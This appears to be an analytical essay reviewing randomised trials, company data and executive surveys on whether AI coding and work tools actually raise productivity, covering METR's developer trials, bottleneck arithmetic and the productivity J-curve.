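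These results partly fit developers, who lose faith in a tool after seeing its mistakes but keep using it because they can edit its code. But the model in the 2015 experiments outperformed the people, so rejecting it cost them money. A developer who gives up on a tool that slows her down isn't showing algorithm aversion, and a vendor can't use the experiments to dismiss her complaint without first showing that the tool would have helped.

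Enthusiasts often reply that sceptics formed their opinions on old models, and there is good evidence that such experience goes out of date quickly. For example, Answer.AI's poor results with Devin date from January 2025 and are a weak guide to the agents on sale now. METR (2026) asked people to estimate how much AI had multiplied the value of their work, and the typical answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 and twice for March 2026. METR suspects that the highest estimates are too high. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew that METR's trials had found developers overestimating their gains.

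Experience with old models can't explain all of the distrust, though. Distrust rose by 15 points between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, when models were improving fast and more developers were using them. In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, so most of them knew recent models well. But only 6.6% trusted AI with important work decisions.

Another reply is that sceptics haven't practised enough. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily users had a favourable view of AI, compared with 62% of all respondents. Practice may have improved their opinion, but people who like a tool also use it more often, and a single survey can't show which came first.

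AI saves some workers far more time than others. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults and found that 55% of workers did not use AI regularly. The 9% who said it saved them eight or more hours a week accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Savings also rose steeply with education, income and seniority, and varied widely between industries. Training everyone else would probably not bring them the same savings, because a senior consultant who writes reports all day has more work that AI can do than a nurse or an electrician has.

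The reply "You're using it wrong" can excuse any failure, so it is useful only when the enthusiast names the model, task and method that would have worked, which the sceptic can then try. If the tool does need long practice, the time spent practising counts against the time it saves. A worker who spends 40 hours learning a tool that saves her one hour a week breaks even after 40 weeks, unless the tool changes so much in that time that she has to learn it again.

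## What controlled trials found, and what users believed

A person who uses an AI tool every day can still be wrong about whether it saves time. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them faster. Other trials have measured speedups, some large, and METR's later data also suggest a speedup.

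### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. Domenic Denicola, for example, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR paid the developers $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway. Each task went through five steps:

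1. The developer chose a real task from the project, such as a bug to fix, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long the task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and sent it to another contributor for review.
5. The developer reported the time spent, including time on changes the reviewer asked for.

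People using AI can write more code or submit more pull requests without getting more done. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI, and then comparing how long the tasks took. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none. METR gave most of them Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and they mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models for programming.

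The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The simple averages differ by 34%, but the coin flips happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by using the forecasts from step 2 as a measure of difficulty. They fitted the equation

log(time) = α + β × (1 if AI was allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast without AI)

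and turned β into a percentage with e^β − 1, which gives 19%. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI slowed these developers. It is much stronger evidence that AI did not give them the speedup they expected.

Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. METR also gave outside experts details of the study design and offered them money for accurate predictions. The 34 economists predicted a cut of 39% on average, and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%. AI had actually increased the time taken, so the experts' predictions were further off than the developers' estimates.

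The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated well with actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They also had some idea of where AI would help. It did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the less time they expected it to save, the more it slowed them down. But overall, they overestimated how much time it would save.

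### Why AI slowed these developers

Becker and colleagues used the screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks to examine 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. The groups they compared were small, so this part of the study is suggestive at best.

The evidence supports several compatible explanations for the slowdown. The developers knew their projects so well that they needed little help, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they had done often. One developer who was new to Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares a change, thought AI had saved him three hours. The projects were also large and complicated, and the models lacked contributors' unwritten knowledge, such as which odd line of code has to stay because older software depends on it.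 Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. They were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they probably kept using it because they were too optimistic about it.

The recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it, and a slightly larger share with nothing happening on the screen. Checking and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

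Several objections to the trial's methods proved weak. Developers broke the ban on AI in only three of 54 recorded tasks. Those who used near-identical editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so an unfamiliar editor doesn't explain the result. Among developers who finished all their assigned tasks, the slowdown was 21%. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by self-reported times, so biased reporting is unlikely to explain the result either.

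Enthusiasts suspected that the developers lacked practice. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found no sign of improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor. The only developer who reported more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI, which seemed to support the enthusiasts. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed him down, and with his tasks included, the speedup for experienced users fell to about zero, though two people are too few to settle the question.

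Some explanations have not been ruled out. Developers who rely heavily on AI may have declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it on half their tasks. Some participants said the experiment led them to overuse AI. Others found work with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study ended. A developer could reasonably accept a slower tool because it is less tiring, but this doesn't explain why she would think it was faster.

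### The follow-up with newer tools

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It had 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

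METR thinks AI probably saved these developers more time than the figures suggest, because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest gains were often missing. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

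Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven would take nine hours each and three would take two hours each. If she submits all ten, the trial measures a 31% reduction in time, from 100 hours to 69. If she holds back the three that AI helps most, it measures a 10% reduction, from 70 hours to 63. METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing for this reason, which limits the error but doesn't establish its size.

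Tasks were also harder to time than in the first trial. Some developers started an agent on one task and worked on another while they waited, so they couldn't easily say how long either had taken. If a developer records an hour for a task but spent 40 minutes of it on something else, AI looks slower than it was. Some developers also didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

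METR has described the result with varying confidence. In its original announcement, it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown, and it bases its belief that AI now helps more largely on conversations with participants. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models bring "material acceleration". The intervals better support the first description.

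*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's published data, found a speedup of 6% for the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster. TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing data and arrived at a speedup of 20%. That figure is better read as a generous guess than as a corrected result, because the allowance assumes that half the data is missing, gives heavy weight to the developer who gained most, and uses values TFD chose to favour a large speedup.

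### Earlier trials with larger gains

METR's first result surprised people partly because earlier studies had found gains. In the 2023 Copilot trial, freelancers with the tool wrote a small web server in 55.8% less time. Becker and colleagues note that the task probably resembled much of the code in the model's training data. The freelancers also had no existing code to understand. They underestimated the tool's benefit, whereas METR's developers overestimated it. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the freelancers estimated a productivity gain of about 35%.

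Cui and colleagues (2025) studied Copilot in the ordinary work of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large American company. Each company gave the tool to a random selection of its developers, and the researchers counted pull requests. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports a combined increase of 26.08% in completed tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites a separate analysis that found an increase of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

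The gains went mostly to junior developers. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. METR's participants had even more experience with their own projects, so METR's first result contradicts the company experiments less than the headline numbers suggest.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found a similar pattern in customer support. They studied about 5,000 agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies to customers. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour than those who didn't have it yet. An earlier version of the study put the gain for novices at 34%, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026), while the most experienced agents gained very little. The assistant was trained on past conversations,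 including those of the best agents, so its suggestions could give beginners knowledge that their experienced colleagues already had. The company chose who got it first, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one, but it covers months of real work.

### Trials from 2026

Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested Figma Make, which turns written instructions into working designs, in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* All four researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. The study randomly assigned the tool to half of 50 designers and 50 product managers. Everyone then had to change a fictional social media app to match pictures of the finished design. They had to make a dark version, then add a menu item, and then create a comment panel that opens with a click.

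Among people who completed the tasks, those with Figma Make took about 20% less time. Product managers gained the most, on the simpler tasks. Designers gained only on the hardest task, and their overall speedup was not statistically significant. As in the Copilot trial, the comparison leaves out people who didn't finish. The tasks also involved copying a picture, so they didn't test a large part of a designer's job, deciding what the picture should look like.

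AI can help people work faster but leave them understanding their work less. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to program a variant of tic-tac-toe for a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the students who had used it did little better than the rest, so timing only the first task would have overstated the agent's benefit.

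Shen and Tamkin (2026), summarised in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), found a related drawback in a randomised experiment on unfamiliar programming tasks. People who had AI help scored 17% lower on a later test of their skills, and those who left everything to the AI learned least. A firm might accept that for a one-off script, but a programmer who has to maintain the code for years will need those skills.

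### Why the results differ

| Study | People and work | AI tool | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Freelancers, one small web server | Copilot | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers, their normal jobs | Copilot | 26% more pull requests |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Support agents, customer chats | Suggested replies | 15% more issues per hour |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers, their own large projects | Mostly Cursor | 19% more time |
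| METR follow-up | 57 developers, their own projects | Mostly newer tools, including agents | 18% less time (returning), 4% less (new) |
| Stewart and colleagues | Designers and product managers, three set tasks | Figma Make | 20% less time |

The largest speedup comes from the simplest and most artificial task, and this pattern holds across many more studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity. The effect, measured as Hedges' g (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group), was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in firms and 0.01 in open-source projects. If results follow a bell curve, 0.73 means the average person with AI does better than about 77% of people without it, and 0.19 means better than about 58%.

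The estimated gains in firms and open-source projects were not statistically different from zero, but with only three studies in firms and four in open-source projects, a useful gain can't be ruled out. The setting explained only about 36% of the variation between studies. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference in gains between students and experienced programmers, so it is less certain that beginners gain most than the company experiments alone suggest.

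Part of the difference comes from what researchers count as time saved. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts a stopwatch view, which times a task with and without the tool, with a ledger view, which compares two whole ways of working up to the point where someone uses the result. On the ledger view, some time that looks saved has only moved, for example from the writer to the person who later finds the mistakes. The Copilot trial took the stopwatch view and timed the task until the web server worked. METR's first trial came closer to the ledger view because it included the time developers spent on reviewers' corrections. The company experiments didn't time anything, and their pull request counts can rise if developers divide their work into smaller pieces.

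The age of the tools also matters, but its effect is hard to separate from other factors. *Agentic Delegation* describes the earlier research as covering only first-generation code completion and chat tools. This is slightly too strong, since METR's developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks where they could use AI, but agents then were far weaker than today's. Maier and colleagues found that the average effect did not grow as they added newer studies, but their search ended in 2025 and many of the studies tested Copilot.

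The ten developers who took part in both METR trials come closest to a comparison over time. They belonged to a group that was 19% slower with AI in the first trial, and they were 18% faster with it in the second. Better models may explain the change, but the developers had also had more practice by then, and they could choose which tasks to submit.

### How much to trust a feeling of speed

The same mistake shows up in tasks much simpler than programming. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people, using tasks that take less than five minutes, such as doing a sum or naming an Olympic medalist. People expected an AI chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task on average. It saved 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, people took ten seconds longer with AI, mostly because they had to write a prompt.

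People accurately predicted how long they would take without AI, expecting 99 seconds and taking 94. With AI, they expected to take 43 seconds but took 86. Experience with AI didn't correct the error. People who had to use AI for their first two tasks chose it more often afterwards than people who had started without it (44.5% of the time compared with 27.7%), and they were more convinced that it was faster. Typing a prompt takes up much of the time in tasks this short, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to a day's programming.

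People may judge their productivity by how much the tool produces. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) found that scientists who accepted more lines of AI code at a time also felt more productive. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said AI tools had increased their productivity, but logs showed that both AI users and non-users were typing more than before. Typing is a crude measure of productivity, so the logs neither confirm nor disprove the reported gain.

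People may also be answering a different question from the one a manager cares about. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers typically said that AI had made them three times as fast but had at most doubled the value of their work. People can do a task very quickly with AI and still gain little if they wouldn't have bothered with it otherwise.

In a separate study, METR (2026) used an AI model to estimate how much time seven of its own staff had saved, based on 5,305 Claude Code sessions. The estimated savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a loose upper limit. In a small sample from one person, work he wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. Several people also estimated their own savings, and all of their estimates were lower than the AI model's. So people's own estimates can be higher than a trial's result and still lower than an AI model's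 estimate.

If most users report a speedup whether or not they had one, a testimonial is almost no evidence of a speedup. Nor is a survey in which 80% of staff say AI saves them time, because a large sample doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. A buyer can't correct for the error by subtracting a standard amount, because METR's developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, while the Copilot freelancers underestimated it. Users are better at judging where AI helps than how much. METR's developers picked out the tasks on which AI did best, so a practitioner could reasonably use her colleagues' opinions to choose which tasks to test.

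### What a 2025 result can't show about later models

When Becker and colleagues published their trial, they said it did not show that AI fails to speed up most developers, or that it would fail to help the same developers in future. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4, and agents now often finish jobs far longer than the two hours the trial allowed for. Citing the 19% slowdown as evidence about the agents of late 2026 is the same kind of mistake as citing the 56% speedup from a small web server.

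The newest evidence suggests much larger gains for some people, but it is weaker than a controlled trial. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI had merged into its public Codex project between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's output was estimated at more than 24 hours of unaided work. The study has no comparison group. Its method comes from METR, whose own AI estimates were usually too high and typically within a factor of two to three of people's. With an error that large, work estimated at 24 hours could be an ordinary eight-hour day's work.

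METR's earlier design can't easily settle the question, because many of the developers who would show the largest gains no longer agree to work without AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the tasks AI does best, but they would have the Copilot trial's main weakness, since nobody would be working on code they had known for years.

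## From faster tasks to results for a firm

AI can speed up a task far more than it speeds up a firm, because most jobs include work that AI doesn't make faster. Several studies from 2026 looked for the gains in finished software, sales and whole economies, and found them smaller there than on individual tasks.

### The bottleneck formula

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as far as that part takes up time. The same arithmetic applies to a job:

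overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. The denominator is the new working time as a share of the old. If AI doubles a worker's speed on 30% of her job, the new time is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the old, so she gets 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18 times as much done.

Further improvements in AI soon add little to her output. If AI made the same 30% of her job ten times faster, her output would rise by 37%, and if it made that part instant, by 43%. However fast AI is, it can't double her output unless it speeds up at least half of her job.

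The other work can also grow. Suppose she spends 20% of her original time reviewing, and AI produces so much more to check that reviewing takes 50% longer. Her total time is then 95% of the original, and her gain falls from 18% to about 5%. If reviewing took 75% longer, she would gain nothing.

For a firm, p has to cover everyone's work, including that of people who don't use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow" because workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. If half of a firm's staff had the 18% gain and the rest had none, the firm would gain about 9%.

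An estimate based on hours of use is similar. According to NBER, American workers used AI for about 1.8 hours a week on average. If AI doubled their speed during those hours, they would do an extra 1.8 hours' worth of work, or 4.5% more in a 40-hour week.

The formula assumes that a firm keeps every step and does the same mix of work. But a firm can drop a step, move people from writing to reviewing, or take on work that it couldn't afford before. The formula is therefore a good first estimate for a firm that buys AI and changes nothing else.

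### From written code to software people use

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain in coding remains by the time software reaches users. They combined public activity on GitHub with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. A developer from the same year would have been a worse comparison, because many people who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

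The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. These are the effects of adopting all three:

| What the researchers counted | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
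| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 times |

Someone could truthfully report from this study that AI raised developers' output by 180%, measured by commits, or by 30%, measured by releases. A vendor would presumably choose the first figure and a sceptic the second.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code AI helps to produce and the human effort that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, extra code would be useless without extra human effort.

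In a simplified version of their model, code and human effort matter equally and both start at 1:

output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

An elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If AI doubles the code and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The tools were not assigned at random, so developers may have adopted an agent just as they started an ambitious project. Demirer and colleagues found no sign that adopters were already speeding up beforehand, and they checked their method by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. The figure for releases is also imprecise because a release can contain any amount of new code, so 30% more releases may contain much more than 30% more software.

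The researchers therefore looked at whether people used the software. They tracked new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps has increased since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of them did not reach even a modest audience.

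The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may take longer than three months to find users. Even good apps compete for people's limited time, which coding tools can't increase. The results also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can be worth building for just five users if it saves each of them an hour a day.

### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company took no part in the analysis.

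It reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI's share of that increase is less certain. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change for coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Adoption alone raised output by about 12%, and the gain grew as developers used AI more. Their preferred estimate is that AI had multiplied output by about 1.5 by April 2026. The rest of the increase appeared across all developers at once in early 2026, and may have come from better models, automatic reviewers or something unrelated to AI. AI therefore multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09.

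Gains varied widely around the average. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, although productive people may use AI more. Developers gained 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down on large, mature projects.

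A target for pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall, so developers weren't padding the count with trivial changes. However, they worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

Review became the bottleneck, as the formula predicts. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company kept up by cutting the share of pull requests that any person reviewed from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that got an automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%.

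The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse, but the measure misses problems that take longer to appear or that developers don't fix by reversing the change, such as code that is hard to maintain. If those problems turn up later, the company will have postponed some of its review work rather than saved it.

Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request. The monthly spending is still small next to a developer's salary.

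He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because this company set no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. They measured code changes, not sales, so the study can't show what the company earned from those changes.

### What executives report

The largest attempt to measure AI's results for firms is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these executives, 89% reported that AI had had no effect on labour productivity. Three of the four national surveys belong to central banks, which recruit executives by phone and don't pay them, so it is much less likely that someone other than the executive is filling in the form.

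The researchers asked executives how AI had affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives could choose no effect, or a rise or fall of either less or more than 5%. The researchers counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, and estimated that AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over the period. More than 90% of the executives reported no effect on the number of employees.

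Executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%. Most of the expected productivity gain came from the 12% of firms that expected AI to raise productivity by more than 5%, while 60% expected no effect. The executives had been good at forecasting their own sales and staff numbers a year ahead, but they had no such record of forecasting AI's effects over three years.

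A second survey sounds much more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) questioned nearly 750 American finance executives in the same winter for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, the executives reported that AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a 3% gain in 2026.

The two surveys agree more closely than their headline figures suggest, because one reports how many firms gained and the other reports the average gain. In the second survey, the median executive also reported no gain, and a minority of firms with gains of 3% or more raised the average. The first survey's average of 0.29% would result if 11 firms in 100 gained about 2.6% each and the other 89 gained nothing.

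The rest of the difference comes mainly from what the surveys asked. Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee, whereas Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker, and an executive may count better service or faster decisions as output. Baslandze and colleagues also asked separately how AI had changed revenue and employment. When they subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue, they got a gain of only 0.6%, and at most a quarter of firms had any gain on this measure.

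Baslandze and colleagues think executives reported a 1.8% gain when the revenue figures implied 0.6% because extra revenue takes time to arrive. They point out that the revenue-based gain expected for 2026 is also 1.8%, which would fit this explanation. But that figure is a forecast by the same executives, who may be overestimating AI's effect, as the developers in METR's study did when they felt faster but were slower. Comparing the forecast with the firms' actual 2026 revenue would help show which explanation is right.

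Executives sound more confident about AI when they talk to investors than when they answer surveys. Fortune reports that 374 S&P 500 companies mentioned AI on earnings calls, and most of them were positive about it. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on these calls, although its effect on productivity isn't clear in national data. Part of the difference is real, because S&P 500 companies are far larger than most of the surveyed firms, and larger firms use AI more. But executives also have a reason to sound optimistic to shareholders that they don't have when they fill in a central bank's survey.

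### Tests of whole jobs

If AI could do entire jobs, fewer human steps would slow it down. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test this with real freelance projects, such as designing a product or building a game. They gave AI agents the same brief and files that a freelancer had received, and people judged whether the result was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, about twice as many as its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

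How much time a firm saves at a given success rate depends on how long it takes to find the failures. Suppose a firm has 100 projects that would each take a person 20 hours, and checking the AI's attempt takes two hours. If the AI succeeds on 2.5% of them and people redo the rest from scratch, the firm spends 2,150 hours instead of 2,000. At 41.3% it spends 1,374 hours, a saving of 31%. The thirteen months of progress between those two rates turned a loss of time into a saving for this kind of work, as long as the checker can recognise a bad result.

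Freelance projects are easier to hand over than most jobs, because the client has already written down what she wants. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand, and on every task all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

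Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A buyer who compared only those scores would have missed a large difference in performance on this kind of work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a problem for firms that hope to use AI to check AI output.

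Epoch's test covers one small organisation, and "meets the standard we expect of an employee" is a demanding requirement. A report that earns 82% may still save its author a day of work. The test is good evidence that these models couldn't replace Epoch's staff, but it doesn't measure how much faster the staff could work with them.

### Sceptical headlines

In August 2025 newspapers reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 AI projects that companies had made public. They then estimated how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool:

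| Kind of tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Put it to successful use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| AI tools for one specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% is every organisation outside the 5% at the bottom right. It includes the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool, and so couldn't have had a failed pilot. Of the 20% that did run a pilot, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate among them was 75%, not 95%. Four in five organisations that piloted general chatbots went on to use them successfully.

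The report's summary contributed to the mistake by describing the 5% as a share of pilots. The report counted a tool as successful only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and it measured returns six months after the pilot. The company in He and colleagues' study needed ten months to reach its target.

Project NANDA had its own stake in the report's conclusions, because it develops technology for networks of AI agents and the report recommended AI systems that learn and remember. Many people who would have dismissed a vendor's survey of 52 organisations repeated this one's findings because they liked them.

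Gartner's figure from October 2026, that only 3% met their savings goals for AI, should be read with the same care. The figure depends on how ambitious those goals were. A firm that planned to cut a cost by 30% and cut it by 20% has missed its goal but still saved a lot of money. Saving money also isn't the main reason most firms buy AI. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives rated reducing labour costs at 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, and improving production efficiency at 2.9. The 3% is poor evidence of how much AI helps, but it is useful evidence that firms set unrealistic savings goals, perhaps because they believed vendors.

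Fortune's headline, "90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity", is closer to the evidence. But in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, only 69% of firms used AI, and the firms that didn't use it shouldn't count as evidence that it doesn't work. If all of those firms reported no effect, as one would expect, then about 84% of the firms that did use AI reported none, which is still a large majority.

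### Whether the gains come late

Enthusiasts often answer these surveys by saying that a major technology pays off only after firms reorganise around it. Electricity is the classic example. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories. The economist Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The large gains came in the 1920s, after owners put a motor in each machine and could arrange the machines in the order of the work.

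Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year until 2004.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) developed a theory of this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve*. When a firm adopts a major technology, it has to invest in things that no one records as output, such as new routines and trained staff. If a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to redesign how it operates, it sells about 10% less with the same staff. Its measured productivity drops, although the ten have made something valuable. In later years the redesign raises sales, and measured productivity is overstated because nobody counts the redesign as an input. On a graph,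 measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J.

Using the theory, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure if statisticians had counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software.

Some recent evidence fits the J-curve. In He and colleagues' study, the gains grew with use and were largest in new code, where developers had the least to reorganise. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that the boom will show up in the data once companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it. Baslandze and colleagues did find that gains in revenue per worker were more closely linked to efforts to improve products and reach customers than to cost cutting. But their measure favours that result, because a firm doesn't raise its revenue per worker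 by saving on electricity or office rent.

The main objection to the J-curve is that most firms don't seem to be making the hidden investment. In the same survey, the median firm had 118 employees and the median planned spending on AI in 2026 was $35,000, or about $300 an employee. Most of the spending goes to subscriptions, services and training. A firm that buys subscriptions but doesn't change how it works isn't in the early dip of a J-curve, and waiting won't improve its results.

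The benefits of AI may also spread differently from those of computers. In the 1990s, much of the productivity growth came from firms giving each worker more equipment, but Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15% of the typical firm's AI gain to added equipment. Firms can rent AI by the month and don't have to build new factories, so the delay before they benefit could be shorter than it was for electricity.

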